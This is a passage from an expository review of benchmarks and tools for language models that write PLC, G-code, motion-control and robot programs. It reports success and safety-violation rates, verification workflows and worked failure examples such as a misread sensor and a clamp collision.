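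CycleGen mostly helped by raising the compilation rate, from 84.93% to 94.89%. About 12% of the programs that compiled still misbehaved, the same share as before, though the newly compiling programs may have been for harder tasks, which would hide some improvement. The tests were also unreliable. In a smaller trial, the reference program passed every scored case in only 75 of 138 usable test suites, because the model had predicted some outputs wrongly. In 327 of 2,408 cases, Chen and colleagues found no correct program among the five, so no method of choosing between them could have helped.

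### Connecting the program to a plant

CycleBench supplies each program with a prepared sequence of inputs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, replace that sequence with a simulated plant. Their benchmark, also from October 2026, describes one scan with three equations:

```
(C[t+1], Y[t]) = Exec(C[t], X[t]; Δt)
P[t+1]         = F(P[t], Y[t], θ[t], Δt)
X[t+1]         = H(P[t+1], θ[t+1])
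```

X stands for the sensor inputs, Y for the outputs, C for the values the program keeps between scans, and P for the state of the plant, such as where the part is and what is holding it. θ covers outside conditions such as a start request, and Δt is the length of a scan. The first equation describes the program's scan, the second describes how the plant changes in response to the outputs, and the third gives the sensor readings for the next scan.

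Kim and colleagues show why this loop is needed using the same error as in the gripper program, a fixed wait. In one of their tasks, the gripper may take between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, and the controller scans every 0.01 seconds. Suppose a program for a similar gripper waits 0.15 seconds and then lifts. If the gripper needs 0.10 seconds, it is holding the part after about ten scans and the lift succeeds. If it needs 0.20 seconds, the lift starts after 15 scans, while the part is still resting on its support in P, and the "holding" input stays off. The program therefore passes with one closing time and fails with the other, although the task allows both.

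PLCWorld has 100 such tasks and runs each program under several conditions, for a total of 473 cases. Half the tasks involve moving equipment into position, and half involve handling parts. They are based on 2,201 project files and documents from real automation work, and were reviewed by four practitioners. The reference programs complete all 473 cases without breaking a safety rule, so the tasks are possible.

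### Finishing the job and staying safe

The benchmark scores each run separately for task success and safety violations. A run succeeds if the plant reaches the required state in time and in a permitted order, and stays there if necessary. A run counts as a safety violation if it breaks at least one stated rule, for example by moving something while an interlock forbids it. A program can therefore complete its task and still violate a safety rule, and a program that does nothing may avoid violations without completing the task.

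The two rates also have different denominators. The success rate covers all cases, including programs too faulty to run. The violation rate covers only programs that reached the simulated plant, since a program that never ran cannot break a safety rule. A third measure, the Execution Gap, looks at the cases whose program passed a preliminary check of its syntax, structure and signals:

Execution Gap = (accepted cases with a task failure, a safety violation or both) ÷ (all accepted cases)

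It shows how often programs that looked acceptable went wrong in the plant. Each of six models wrote three programs per task, for a total of 1,419 cases per model.

| Model | Task success | Success with no violation | Runs with a violation | Execution Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 61.5% | 231 of 1,393 (16.6%) | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2% | 57.2% | 174 of 1,170 (14.9%) | 30.7% |
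| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 48.4% | 217 of 1,028 (21.1%) | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2% | 46.2% | 341 of 1,299 (26.3%) | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3% | 34.6% | 250 of 924 (27.1%) | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 1.9% | 58 of 219 (26.5%) | 87.7% |

Across all cases, GPT-5.5 completed more without a violation than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Gemini has the smaller Execution Gap. The Execution Gap excludes programs that fail the preliminary check, and far more of Gemini's programs failed it.

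GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy tasks, 84.09% of medium tasks and 24.51% of hard tasks. An easy task involves one basic function, such as gripping a part, and a medium task combines several functions of a single job. In a hard task, independent jobs share equipment or space. For example, assembly, inspection, rework and removal all use the same rotating table in one hard task, and the program must clear every tool before the table turns.

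Safety violations also become more common as tasks get harder. Based on counts calculated from the published rates, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 3 of 318 easy runs, 26 of 580 medium runs and 202 of 495 hard runs. The rate was highest on hard motion-control tasks, at 84 of 129 runs. Those 129 runs come from at most 45 programs, each tested under several conditions, so a few bad programs can shift the rate considerably.

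The gripper that lifts too early is a clear example of the problem, but probably not a typical failure of a strong model today. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 97.83% of the easy part-handling cases. The instructions may have helped, because they include a warning to every model that "an output command is not proof that its physical action has finished", as well as the meaning of each sensor and the time each device takes. With those facts in the prompt, the remaining difficulty is keeping track of several jobs that can interfere with each other.

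Task size may also explain part of the drop. Easy tasks have eight or nine signals on average, while hard handling tasks have 57.5 and hard motion tasks 128.4. Kim and colleagues therefore don't attribute the drop to coordination alone. They did rule out that the programs were correct but too slow, since doubling the time allowed raised GPT-5.5's success rate only from 62.65% to 63.99%.

The simulation behind these results leaves out contact forces and deformation, and nobody has compared its plants with measurements from real equipment. Each model also wrote its program in one attempt, without tools, whereas a coding agent with access to the simulator could have tested and revised its program. The success rate rose from 2.2% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 62.7% for the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, and AI companies have since released stronger models. The exact scores are probably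 out of date, but it is less clear whether the gap between easy and hard tasks has closed.

### Four workflows that generate and verify

Several systems check PLC programs before delivering them. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) combined a language model with a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, which searches a program's possible states for violations of a stated property. A user guided the process. According to *LLM4PLC*, models such as GPT-4 failed to produce valid PLC programs at the time. Agents4PLC divides planning, coding, debugging and verification among several agents. *AutoPLC* (2024) describes a system for the dialects of particular controller manufacturers, which retrieves similar programs and uses the manufacturer's compiler for repairs. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed the newest system, *SemaPLC*, at the appliance maker Midea and the robot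 maker KUKA. It delivers a program only if its logs record that the current version passed a review against the requirement, compiled, and passed a set of tests run on the program.

The early systems did improve on the models of their day. LLM4PLC raised the rate of successful generation from 47% to 72%, and Agents4PLC, using GPT-4o, produced verifiable programs for 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones, according to the summary in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026). The Agents4PLC results come from a set of only 23 tasks.

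Kim and colleagues adapted all four systems to PLCWorld, ran each with GPT-5.5, and compared them with a single set of programs that GPT-5.5 had written directly. The last column below comes from a separate measurement on 18 tasks.

| Method | Success, all 473 cases | Success, 170 hard cases | Runs with a violation | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 directly | 61.1% | 46 | 88 of 459 | 11,500 |
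| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 29 | 91 of 469 | 48,300 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 20 | 85 of 473 | 73,100 |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 44 | 73 of 467 | 31,000 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 18 | 90 of 470 | 523,900 |

No workflow consistently improved results. On handling tasks of medium difficulty, SemaPLC had a 94.79% success rate and no violations, while GPT-5.5 alone had an 85.42% success rate and a 5.56% violation rate. On hard handling tasks, SemaPLC did much worse than GPT-5.5 alone. AutoPLC had the best overall result, but its lead of 1.9 points is well within the margin of error. Results were similar on CycleBench, where direct requests produced correct programs 74.63% of the time, and adapted versions of Agents4PLC, LLM4PLC and AutoPLC did so 76.33%, 74.42% and 62.92% of the time.

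Part of the explanation is that none of the systems could run its program in the simulated plant before submitting it. LLM4PLC's model checker examined a plan the model had written, not the final code. AutoPLC relied on compilation, and 179 of the 452 cases whose programs compiled still ended in a task failure or a violation.

Formal verification also often timed out at the 120-second limit, on 63 of LLM4PLC's 100 tasks and 69 of Agents4PLC's. PLCWorld is therefore a poor test of what verification could achieve with more time. Agents4PLC verified all of its properties on 11 tasks. The programs for those tasks succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rules, and all three failures came from one program. Those tasks may have been among the simpler ones.

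### A misread sensor

In that program's task, a gripper already holds a part and has to release it onto a receiver that is ready for it. The input `X22` turns on once the receiver has the part. GPT-5.5, working inside Agents4PLC, treated `X22` as the signal that the receiver was ready, so its program opens the gripper only when `X22` is on.

In the simulated plant, `X22` is off at the start because the receiver is empty. The program waits for `X22` before opening the gripper, but `X22` cannot turn on until the gripper opens and the part arrives. Nothing moves during the 1,600 scans under any of the three conditions.

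Agents4PLC had checked this program and passed it. The same model generated the program and the properties to verify from the same description, and both contain the same mistake. So the check was not independent, even though Agents4PLC derives the properties from the written requirements without using the code. The program satisfies both a property that allows the gripper to open only if `X22` is on and one that requires `X22` to be on whenever the gripper opens before the task is complete.

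The verifier had no model of the plant, so it let every input take any value at any time. It checked runs in which `X22` turned on by itself, which can't happen in the plant, and in those runs the program satisfied the properties. A test with prepared inputs could miss the error for the same reason if its writer also thought that `X22` meant "ready" and switched it on at the start.

This failure broke no safety rule, and on a real line somebody would notice it because production would stop. It is one case, and Kim and colleagues do not estimate how common such shared misreadings are. But it shows that a valid proof about the code can still be useless for understanding the machine, because the proof depends on what someone believes each sensor means.

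### SemaPLC's own results

SemaPLC looks much better in its developers' evaluation than in PLCWorld. Tu and colleagues tested it with seven models on two sets of tasks. The first set has 117 tasks, each calling for a small, self-contained program that a separate verifier checked against specified properties. On average, SemaPLC passed 72.6% of these tasks, against 63.9% for Agents4PLC, the best of the older systems. A program passes if it satisfies at least 80% of its properties, so a passing program can still violate some. The tasks come from the Agents4PLC benchmark, and the team had to correct 53 of them for errors such as wrong constants and contradictory properties, so earlier scores on that benchmark deserve some caution.

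The second set has 65 tasks, each of which is to write the program for a section of an industrial plant inside an existing project. Its score measures how closely the program's outputs match those of a reference while it runs. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100, and the best older system averaged 31.4.

The advantage is largest for weaker models and almost disappears for the strongest. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC scored 65.4 on the plant sections and Agents4PLC scored 63.6. This makes the PLCWorld result, which also used GPT-5.5, less surprising. The evaluations also test different things, because SemaPLC's running tests use inputs set by hand and check the response, while in PLCWorld the plant produces them.

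Testing a program by running it catches mistakes that a compiler cannot. In one section of a coking refinery, the controller must use a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2500 when the flow transmitter is faulty, and the fault takes priority. SemaPLC's first program compiled, but it used one fixed value for both situations, so it gave 2500 instead of 500 in a simulated low flow. SemaPLC traced the error to the value that the program passed to a control block and changed it. When SemaPLC repeated the checks, the program gave the right setpoint in both situations.

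Tu and colleagues added verification steps one at a time to measure the effect of each, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The score on the plant sections rose from 23.1 with no verification to 30.3 with a review against the requirement, 43.7 when compilation was added, and 54.1 when running tests was added as well. Much of the gain came from programs that had previously failed to build or hadn't provided the outputs needed for the test. With all three steps, 24.4% of the test's checks still found a wrong value.

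Formal verification can fail on programs that use timers. In a separate sample, 32 programs contained a common kind of timer, and the verifier could neither prove nor disprove any of their 174 properties. A program that closes the gripper, waits half a second and lifts would normally use such a timer.

Chen and colleagues also ran SemaPLC on CycleBench with GPT-4o, and only 45.85% of its final programs were correct, compared with 72.76% for GPT-4o alone. They had limited the system to 12 model calls and two dollars per task, which may have stopped many repairs halfway. Still, 69 of the 75 programs that SemaPLC accepted were correct, though it also rejected 42 correct ones. A factory might tolerate those rejections, since an engineer can review a rejected program, whereas an accepted one is more likely to go straight to the next stage.

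### Assembling tested blocks

The most favourable results come from a different kind of task. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from ABB, a large supplier of control systems for refineries, power stations and similar plants. The system takes as input a control narrative, a document in which a customer's engineers describe how the plant should behave. In one example, acid may flow into a reactor only while the level is above 20% and below 90%.

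Spec2Control divides the document into sections, picks out the function blocks each section needs and identifies a control strategy, such as keeping two flows in a fixed ratio. GPT-5 then chooses the blocks, connects them and fills in their settings. Ordinary software turns the result into a diagram for an engineer to inspect. The blocks for sensors, valves and control loops already exist, so the model doesn't write them. In commercial use, they come from libraries that engineers have tested extensively.

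The team evaluated the system on 65 sections from ten plant descriptions. GPT-5 chose the right control strategy every time. It made 98.6% of the strategy's connections correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. In the other five cases, it either missed a value in the document or supplied one that the document didn't contain. The researchers report equally good output on parts of several commercial ABB projects. Each part used a single strategy and no sequence of steps.

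These percentages are not directly comparable with those from PLCWorld or CycleBench. Koziolek and colleagues compared diagrams with a reviewed baseline and didn't simulate the sensors and actuators. They scored the connections in the control strategy but left out the "glue logic" between blocks, such as timers and combinations of conditions, because engineers can write it correctly in many ways. Many of the CycleBench errors occurred in this kind of logic. The test library also made some safety features awkward to express, and the model sometimes devised its own logic for them or omitted them.

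Tu and colleagues based their 65 plant sections on the same ten descriptions. When they ran the resulting Structured Text and compared its outputs with a reference, even GPT-5.5 with SemaPLC scored only 65.4. This does not contradict the 98.6%, because the language, blocks and scoring all differ, and a missing output counts as zero. But it suggests that correct connections on a diagram are not enough to ensure correct behaviour in operation.

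The ABB test and PLCWorld also involve different kinds of control, and a model can be good at the first kind but poor at the second. Much of the ABB test involves holding a level, flow or temperature steady, and about a dozen well-known strategies cover most such cases. The test did not include sequences such as starting up and shutting down. PLCWorld's hard tasks are mostly sequences, with several of them competing for the same equipment.

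### Working under an engineer's supervision

ABB estimates that Spec2Control saves 94% to 96% of the labour. The estimate assumes that an engineer needs 86 to 128 minutes to build a typical section by hand, but only about five minutes to correct the syntax of a generated one. It leaves out the time to check that the section works correctly, a median of 42.8 minutes, because engineers must do this in either case. Including that time on both sides reduces the saving to between 63% and 72%, which is still large. All of these times are estimates, and nobody timed engineers doing the work both ways.

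SemaPLC's developers report a smaller saving from actual use. KUKA has built the system into its engineering software, and PLC development time reportedly fell by an average of 45% across several internal projects. Tu and colleagues do not explain how the projects measured the reduction or what baseline they used. They still expect engineers to test each program on the plant and lead the commissioning.

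For now, the evidence favours this kind of supervised use over unattended programming. A model can quickly write a first version, and an engineer can concentrate on what automatic checks handle badly: the meaning of each sensor, the order of movements, and equipment that several jobs share.

Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, built an assistant around this division of work. It has four levels of access, the lowest of which only lets it answer questions. At the next level, it writes code when the engineer asks. The engineer has to start the compilation separately, then confirm before the program goes to the controller. They demonstrated the assistant on a small machine that pushes chrome, red and black metal discs onto a conveyor and sorts them into boxes.

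The assistant had the machine's full list of inputs and outputs, its signal names and some of its existing programs, but the researchers still had to explain where the magazines of discs were, what their sensors reported when the magazines were loaded, which way the belt ran and in what order the discs passed the actuators. They have not yet measured how much this information improves the code, but they report that agents often write correct programs only when given the layout of the real plant. An engineer who works beside the machine knows these things and may not think to put them in the prompt.

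## Where do models go wrong in machining and motion-control programs?

In machining, much of what an engineer knows never appears in the program. The same line of G-code can be safe or destructive, depending on the active modal settings and how the operator has clamped the metal. The best current models write programs that machine most parts accurately in simulation, but they still ruin some, mainly through mistakes about tool offsets and the part's position.

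### Seven lines of G-code

Suppose a programmer wants to cut a groove 10 mm long and 0.5 mm deep, then move on to the next groove. Z0 is the top surface of the metal, and the tool is already turning.

```
G90 G54
G0 Z5
G0 X0 Y0
G1 Z-0.5 F100
G1 X10
G0 Z5
G0 X60
```

`G90` selects absolute coordinates, which are measured from a fixed zero point, and `G54` selects the first stored work offset, which sets where that point is on the machine. `G0` moves the machine at full speed, and the `G1` cuts run at 100 mm a minute.

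The program never sets the units. If the machine is set to inches, the cut is 0.5 × 25.4 = 12.7 mm deep and 254 mm long, and the tool advances at 2,540 mm a minute. The soft limits would probably catch the last line, because 60 inches is 1,524 mm and a typical machining centre travels about 600 mm. A program for a smaller part might stay within those limits and trigger no warning.

The other settings matter as much. On a machine in relative mode (`G91`), each number is a distance from the current position, so without `G90` the tool would rise 5 mm, come down 0.5 mm and cut nothing. The wrong work offset puts the groove in the wrong place. If the new tool is 20 mm longer than the length recorded in the control, the tip goes 20 mm too deep.

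Suppose the units are right, but a clamp stands between X30 and X45 and rises 12 mm above the metal. The last line moves the tool at full speed 5 mm above the metal, so it hits the clamp. A height of 15 mm would have cleared it. A syntax checker accepts the program in both cases because every line is a legal command. Knowing G-code better would not reveal the clamp either, since the file does not mention it.

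### A hundred simulated parts

Early chat models had trouble with much simpler jobs. In *Slice-100K* (2024), GPT-4 struggled to rescale a single S-shaped layer of a 3D-printing program.

*MillBill* (2026) tests current models on 100 part designs from a public library. For each part, an agent received the design, the shape of the raw block, the material and a list of available cutters. It could write and run Python code, and it had to return one G-code program for each setup (an orientation in which the machine holds the part). Ninety of the parts need more than one setup. A simulator then carried out the cuts and measured how much of the finished surface was within 0.1 mm of the design. Surface outside that tolerance has either excess material, which another pass can remove, or a gouge, which is permanent.

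| Who planned the cuts | Parts scored | Within 0.1 mm | Gouged | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 82 | 7.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 100 | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 99 | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| The team's harness, no language model | 100 | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| The team's harness with Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

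Qwen, a mid-sized open-weight model, scored lower than the uncut blocks, which already had 10.6% of their surface within tolerance.

The results varied widely from part to part, which the averages don't show. GPT-6 Astra got at least 99% of the surface right on about half of its parts, but less than 80% on seven. On one part it got only 1.1% right, leaving excess material over most of the surface, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 87.8% right on the same part. A shop that made these parts without checking them would get many good ones and a few that had to be scrapped.

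The agents that wrote their own code made mistakes mainly in tool offsets and in converting coordinates for setups where the part lies on its side. When an operator turns a part onto its side, a direction that was sideways becomes vertical, and the zero point moves to a different corner. If a model reverses one axis, a hole that belongs 10 mm from the left edge ends up 10 mm from the right edge. Some agents also added passes to remove sharp edges, and these passes cut into the part.

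The team's harness avoids such mistakes by not letting the model handle coordinates. Ordinary software recognises the part's features, chooses the setups, drafts a plan by standard shop practice, generates every tool path and simulates the result. The model can only revise the operations, tools and cutting parameters. The harness reaches 97.0% with no model, so Qwen's improvement from 7.9% to 97.4% comes almost entirely from that software.

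This doesn't show that the harness plans better than a frontier model. The harness could simulate its programs and build each setup up to three times, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received no feedback and had a budget of two dollars per part. With a single build, the harness scored 95.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the harness on about half of the parts, but its average was lower because its failures were larger. Nobody has tested GPT-6 Astra with the same feedback.

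The test also leaves out much of what makes machining difficult. The simulator has no clamps, so the crash in the seven-line program would not affect the score. It does not check whether the tool holder hits anything. It also ignores cutting forces, vibration and wear, so a cutting speed that would destroy the tool could still get a full score. The prompt included instructions to select millimetres and absolute coordinates, so the test does not measure how often models forget to do so. There seems to be no published count of that error for current models.

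### A chain of checks

Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert (2025), in *GLLM*, describe a system that writes G-code from a plain-language request and checks it before anyone runs it. The model first extracts the details it needs, such as dimensions, depth of cut and feed rate. The system asks the user for anything missing and draws the planned path for approval. After the model writes the program, software applies these checks and returns any error to the model for another attempt:

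- Every command must be on a list of known commands. `G022`, a slip for `G02`, fails.
- Nothing may follow `M30`, the command that ends the program.
- The program may not make a rapid move while the tool is cutting.
- When drilling, the tool may not move sideways below a safe height.
- The path must match the one the user approved.

The last check uses the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points are. For each point in one set, the software finds the nearest point in the other. The largest of these gaps, taken in both directions, is the distance:

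```
h(A, B) = max over a in A of (distance from a to the nearest point in B)
d(A, B) = max(h(A, B), h(B, A))
```

The program passes if d is within a chosen tolerance, but the published algorithm uses only the X and Y coordinates. The groove runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) whether it is 0.5 mm or 12.7 mm deep, so depth doesn't affect d. Missing units don't affect it either, because the numbers in the file are the same. The measure also ignores order, so a program that visits the corners of a square in the wrong sequence, and cuts along the diagonals, can still match. None of the five checks has any information about clamps.

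Abdelaal and colleagues tested four models on six tasks, such as milling a hexagon or drilling a grid of holes, with five runs each. The two best models succeeded about 80% of the time when given an ordinary written request. Adding retrieved passages from G-code and machine manuals lowered the success rate of all four models. When the prompt listed the details extracted from the request in a fixed structure, the same two models succeeded every time.

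Those perfect scores mean only that the programs passed the same validation tests that had guided their corrections, so an error that the tests cannot detect does not lower the score. The models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, are also long out of date. The system can show the finished program in a three-dimensional machining simulator, where a person would probably notice a groove 12.7 mm deep, but the user has to load the file by hand.

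### Two claims on the same space

In *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, Lee (2026) proposes a check that does include clamps, by applying separation logic to physical space. (CNC, or computer numerical control, is the usual name for machine tools that run such programs.) Separation logic is a method for proving that different parts of a program use separate areas of computer memory. Its main operator, P * Q, holds only if P and Q have no memory address in common.

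The method divides the machine's working space into small cubes and labels each one as tool, environment, stock or empty. The environment includes clamps and other fixtures, and stock is the metal to be cut. A collision occurs when the tool and the environment occupy the same cube.

Before the proof starts, a parser follows the program and works out which cubes the tool passes through on each move:

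```
V_path = path ⊕ V_tool ⊕ B_ε
```

The symbol ⊕ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other. Here it thickens the path by the shape of the tool and by a safety margin ε for machine inaccuracy. A rapid move may pass only through empty cubes, while a cutting move may also pass through stock cubes, which then become empty.

Suppose that in the seven-line program the cubes are 1 mm wide, the tool is 6 mm across, the margin is 2 mm and the clamp extends 10 mm on either side of Y0. With the margin, the last rapid move sweeps from X5 to X65 and from Y−5 to Y5, at every height above Z3. It overlaps the clamp in a box from X30 to X45, Y−5 to Y5 and Z3 to Z12. The proof fails because that box contains 1,350 cubes.

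*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026) connects this check to a language model. Listing every shared cube would make the prompt too long, so the model receives only the smallest box containing them. The message identifies the line that failed, gives the box's limits in X, Y and Z, and includes an instruction to rewrite the nearby lines so that the tool avoids the box. It can also include a suggestion to raise the tool before moving sideways. The model tries again until the proof succeeds.

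This is more useful than "collision detected" because it gives the model the obstacle's location. But a successful proof rules out only collisions. The 12.7 mm groove passes if the block is 30 mm thick, because cutting moves may go through stock. Lee's input language contains only variable assignments, rapid moves and straight cuts, so it would need an extension to cover units, relative coordinates and tool changes. The proof also depends on the map matching the machine, so it no longer applies if the operator moves the clamp after loading the map.

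The method can also reject safe programs. Some machines do not follow a straight line in a rapid move, so the parser checks the whole box between the start and end points, since the tool might pass anywhere in it. A diagonal move across a 50 mm square passes only if the whole square is empty, even if the clamp is in a corner that the tool would never approach. This is a sensible precaution, but it conflicts with Lee's description of the feedback as free of false positives.

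Lee has not tested the method on a real machine or a benchmark, and *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* leaves full experimental validation to future work. It does demonstrate the first step, reading the surfaces of a standard test part from a design file. How often a model would find a safe path after receiving the error message is unknown.

### Valid 3D-printing files with harmful settings

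A 3D printer can follow the right path and still produce a bad part if the temperature, the flow of plastic or the cooling is wrong. In *LLM-ADAM*, Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot such settings in a G-code file. The models did not write any programs. The team printed 200 parts on two desktop printers in two plastics and classified each by inspection as good, short of plastic, over-filled, warped or covered in fine strings.

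Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right class for 59.5% of the parts when given only a shortened G-code file and a carefully written prompt. Accuracy rose to 87.5% when the work was divided into steps. One model extracted the settings from the file, and another extracted the recommended ranges from the manuals for the printer and the plastic. Ordinary code then compared the two and put the deviations in a table. For example, if a manual recommends 200 to 220 °C and the file sets 230 °C, the table shows a deviation of 10 °C, or half the width of the range. A model then chose the class using the table and the file.

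Dividing the task may explain the improvement, as the team says, but part of the gain could come from the manuals, which the single model wasn't given.

Most of the remaining errors were false alarms. In a preliminary test that included eight good parts, the best combinations of models recognised only four, and one combination recognised none. Some good parts in the collection printed well with settings outside the normal range, so a table of ranges cannot replace knowledge of how the settings interact. False alarms do little harm if a person reviews each flagged file, but they would make the system annoying in daily use.

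### Motion-control libraries

Some factory machines, such as those that make semiconductors, run Python or C++ programs that call a motion library, rather than programs in G-code or PLC languages. In *MCCoder*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied one such library, WMX3, which has more than 1,000 functions and can control up to 128 axes. Many functions have several versions that share a name but take different arguments, and even experienced engineers have to check which one they need.

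The system first uses a model to split the request into subtasks. It searches the library's documentation and sample code for each one, and the model writes a program from the results. The program then runs on simulated axes, and the software records every axis's position each millisecond. If the simulation reports an error, the system looks up the relevant documentation and the model tries again, up to about three times.

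The benchmark has 186 tasks. An easy one is to move a single axis to position 130.2 at a given speed. A hard one links several movements, for instance by starting axis 1 when axis 3 has 500 units left to travel. Li and colleagues compared each program's recorded motion with that of a reference program, once using only the points where the axes stop and once using the whole path. The baseline is the same model with document retrieval but without the other steps.

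| Model | End points right: baseline | End points right: full system | Whole path right: baseline | Whole path right: full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7% | 82.8% | 64.0% | 69.4% |
| o3-mini | 55.4% | 72.6% | 44.1% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.1% | 81.7% | 53.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 79.0% | 56.5% | 66.1% |

With the full system, the two measures differ by 12 to 16 percentage points for every model. Many programs therefore move the axes to the right place by the wrong path. The wrong path may not matter for a simple transfer in open space, but it does for a cutting tool or an axis that has to avoid its neighbour.

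Two of GPT-4o's baseline scores may be swapped in the table. The whole-path score is higher than the end-point score, although the whole path is supposed to be the stricter test, and the other three baselines show the opposite pattern. If the scores are swapped, the average relative improvement in end points is about 26%, not the reported 33%. The system helps either way, most of all on hard tasks, where DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 32.6% to 76.1%.

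In 76.3% of the errors that the simulation reported for GPT-4o, the model called a real function with wrong arguments. Another 8.2% were wrong function calls, and the remaining 15.5% were syntax errors, among which the team counts invented functions and libraries. These groups do not match the narrow definition of hallucination, because some of the wrong arguments were invented too. In one case, the model used a name for an S-shaped speed profile that did not exist in the library, and the error message suggested the correct name, `SCurve`. The percentages also leave out programs that ran without an error but moved an axis to the wrong place.

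The team built a demonstration machine with five linear axes and a six-axis robot arm, but the pass rates come from simulation. All four models are now old, and there appears to be no comparable test of a 2026 model on a commercial motion library.

### Reading the machine's display

Another way to catch a wrong program is to show the model the state of the machine. In *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a G-code program and a screenshot of a lathe's control screen. Three lights on the screen show whether the collet, the sleeve that grips the workpiece, is closed and whether the X and Z axes have found their reference positions. A program may start the spindle only if the collet is closed, and it may move an axis only if that axis has its reference.

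There were only 16 pairs of programs and screenshots, so one case changes a score by more than six percentage points. The model correctly judged whether the program and the screen were consistent in 11 of the 16 cases without examples, and in 12 with seven worked examples in the prompt. It read the X light correctly in 15 cases instead of 10 when it also received an enlarged view of the lights.

The model read the collet light less accurately when it was given examples. It was right 11 times without examples, 5 times with them, and 8 times with both the examples and the enlarged view. Hashem Pour and colleagues suggest that this light's different size and appearance may be the reason. A wrong answer is serious because a lathe that starts with an open collet can throw the workpiece. Newer models probably read screens better, but the control already has this information in electronic form,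 so a program can read the signal directly instead of relying on a model to interpret an image.

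## How well do models write programs for robots?

Robot programs show the clearest recent progress of the three kinds of code for machines. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model could not connect to a robot dog without human help. By November 2026, agents that first practised in a simulator were completing almost every task on some robot benchmarks. Much of this success depends on functions that people write for the models to call. A model may also invent instructions when it writes in a robot maker's own language, unless it has the manual.

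### From worked examples to coding agents

In 2022, Liang and colleagues had a model write its program in one go from a few worked examples. Their method of having the model write any missing functions also solved a then-record 39.8% of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. For robots, the team built RoboCodeGen, a set of 37 tasks that tests spatial reasoning and nested program logic, according to *Beyond NL2Code*.

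Many variations followed, including VoxPoser (2023), in which the model's code builds a 3D map of where the gripper should go and what it should avoid. *Code as Agent Harness* lists others, including a system that learns to write robot programs from videos and one that turns the model's program into a behaviour tree, a structured controller that constrains how the program runs.

The main change by 2026 is that coding agents test and revise their first drafts. Some also save functions that worked and reuse them in later tasks.

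### Stacking one cube on another

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, wrote the program below for Fu and colleagues. It puts a red cube on a green one. This version omits the comments and shortens the variable names, but the steps are the same.

```
red, _, red_size = get_object_pose("red cube", return_bbox_extent=True)
green, _, green_size = get_object_pose("green cube", return_bbox_extent=True)
target = green + [0, 0, red_size[2]/2 + green_size[2]/2]

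grip, angle = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
goto_pose(grip, angle, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(target, (0, 0, 1, 0), z_approach=0.1)
open_gripper()
```

The first two lines find the position and size of each cube. The third calculates the target position for the centre of the red cube, which is directly above the centre of the green cube by half the red cube's height plus half the green cube's height. The arm then moves to the red cube, grips it, carries it to the target and lets go.

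The model wrote the order of the steps and one line of arithmetic, and the supplied functions handle everything else. `get_object_pose` finds a named object and returns its position. `sample_grasp_pose` chooses where and at what angle to grip it, and `goto_pose` calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper there.

The model wrote this version after reinforcement learning, which trained it by rewarding programs that completed the task in a simulator. Its earlier program calculated a position above the green cube, moved the empty gripper there and opened it, without picking up the red cube. That program contains no code hallucination, since every function in it exists and the Python is valid, but it leaves out the step of picking up a cube, which a gripper must do before it can put one down. On a real arm, the training raised the number of successes in 25 attempts from 3 to 19, compared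 with 21 for a human-written program.

Even the better version never checks whether the gripper is holding the cube after it closes. The drinks-can program from 2022 also lacks this check.

### Four ways for a robot program to fail

Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, examined programs that eight models wrote for eight tasks, ranging from grasping an object to opening a wine bottle. They ran each combination of model, task and instruction 50 times in simulation, and sorted the failures into four classes:

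- Nonsense: the output includes explanations or forbidden import statements, so the robot's software cannot run it.
- Disorder: the steps are in the wrong order. For example, the gripper opens before it reaches the bin.
- Infeasible: the program sends the arm somewhere it cannot reach. This happens partly because the camera can see further than the arm can extend.
- Badpose: the gripper arrives at the right place but at the wrong angle.

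The last three involve knowledge of the robot and the task, not of Python. The table gives the combined counts for all eight models on two of the tasks, using VoxPoser. The shortest instruction names only an object and an action, such as "throw the rubbish". The next adds the purpose, to get the rubbish into the bin, and the longest also states the space the arm can work in.

| Task and instruction | Failures in 400 runs | Nonsense | Disorder | Infeasible | Badpose |
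|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish: action only | 202 | 74 | 90 | 38 | 0 |
| Rubbish: with purpose | 166 | 87 | 24 | 23 | 32 |
| Rubbish: with purpose and workspace | 126 | 82 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Wine bottle: with purpose | 330 | 94 | 25 | 18 | 193 |

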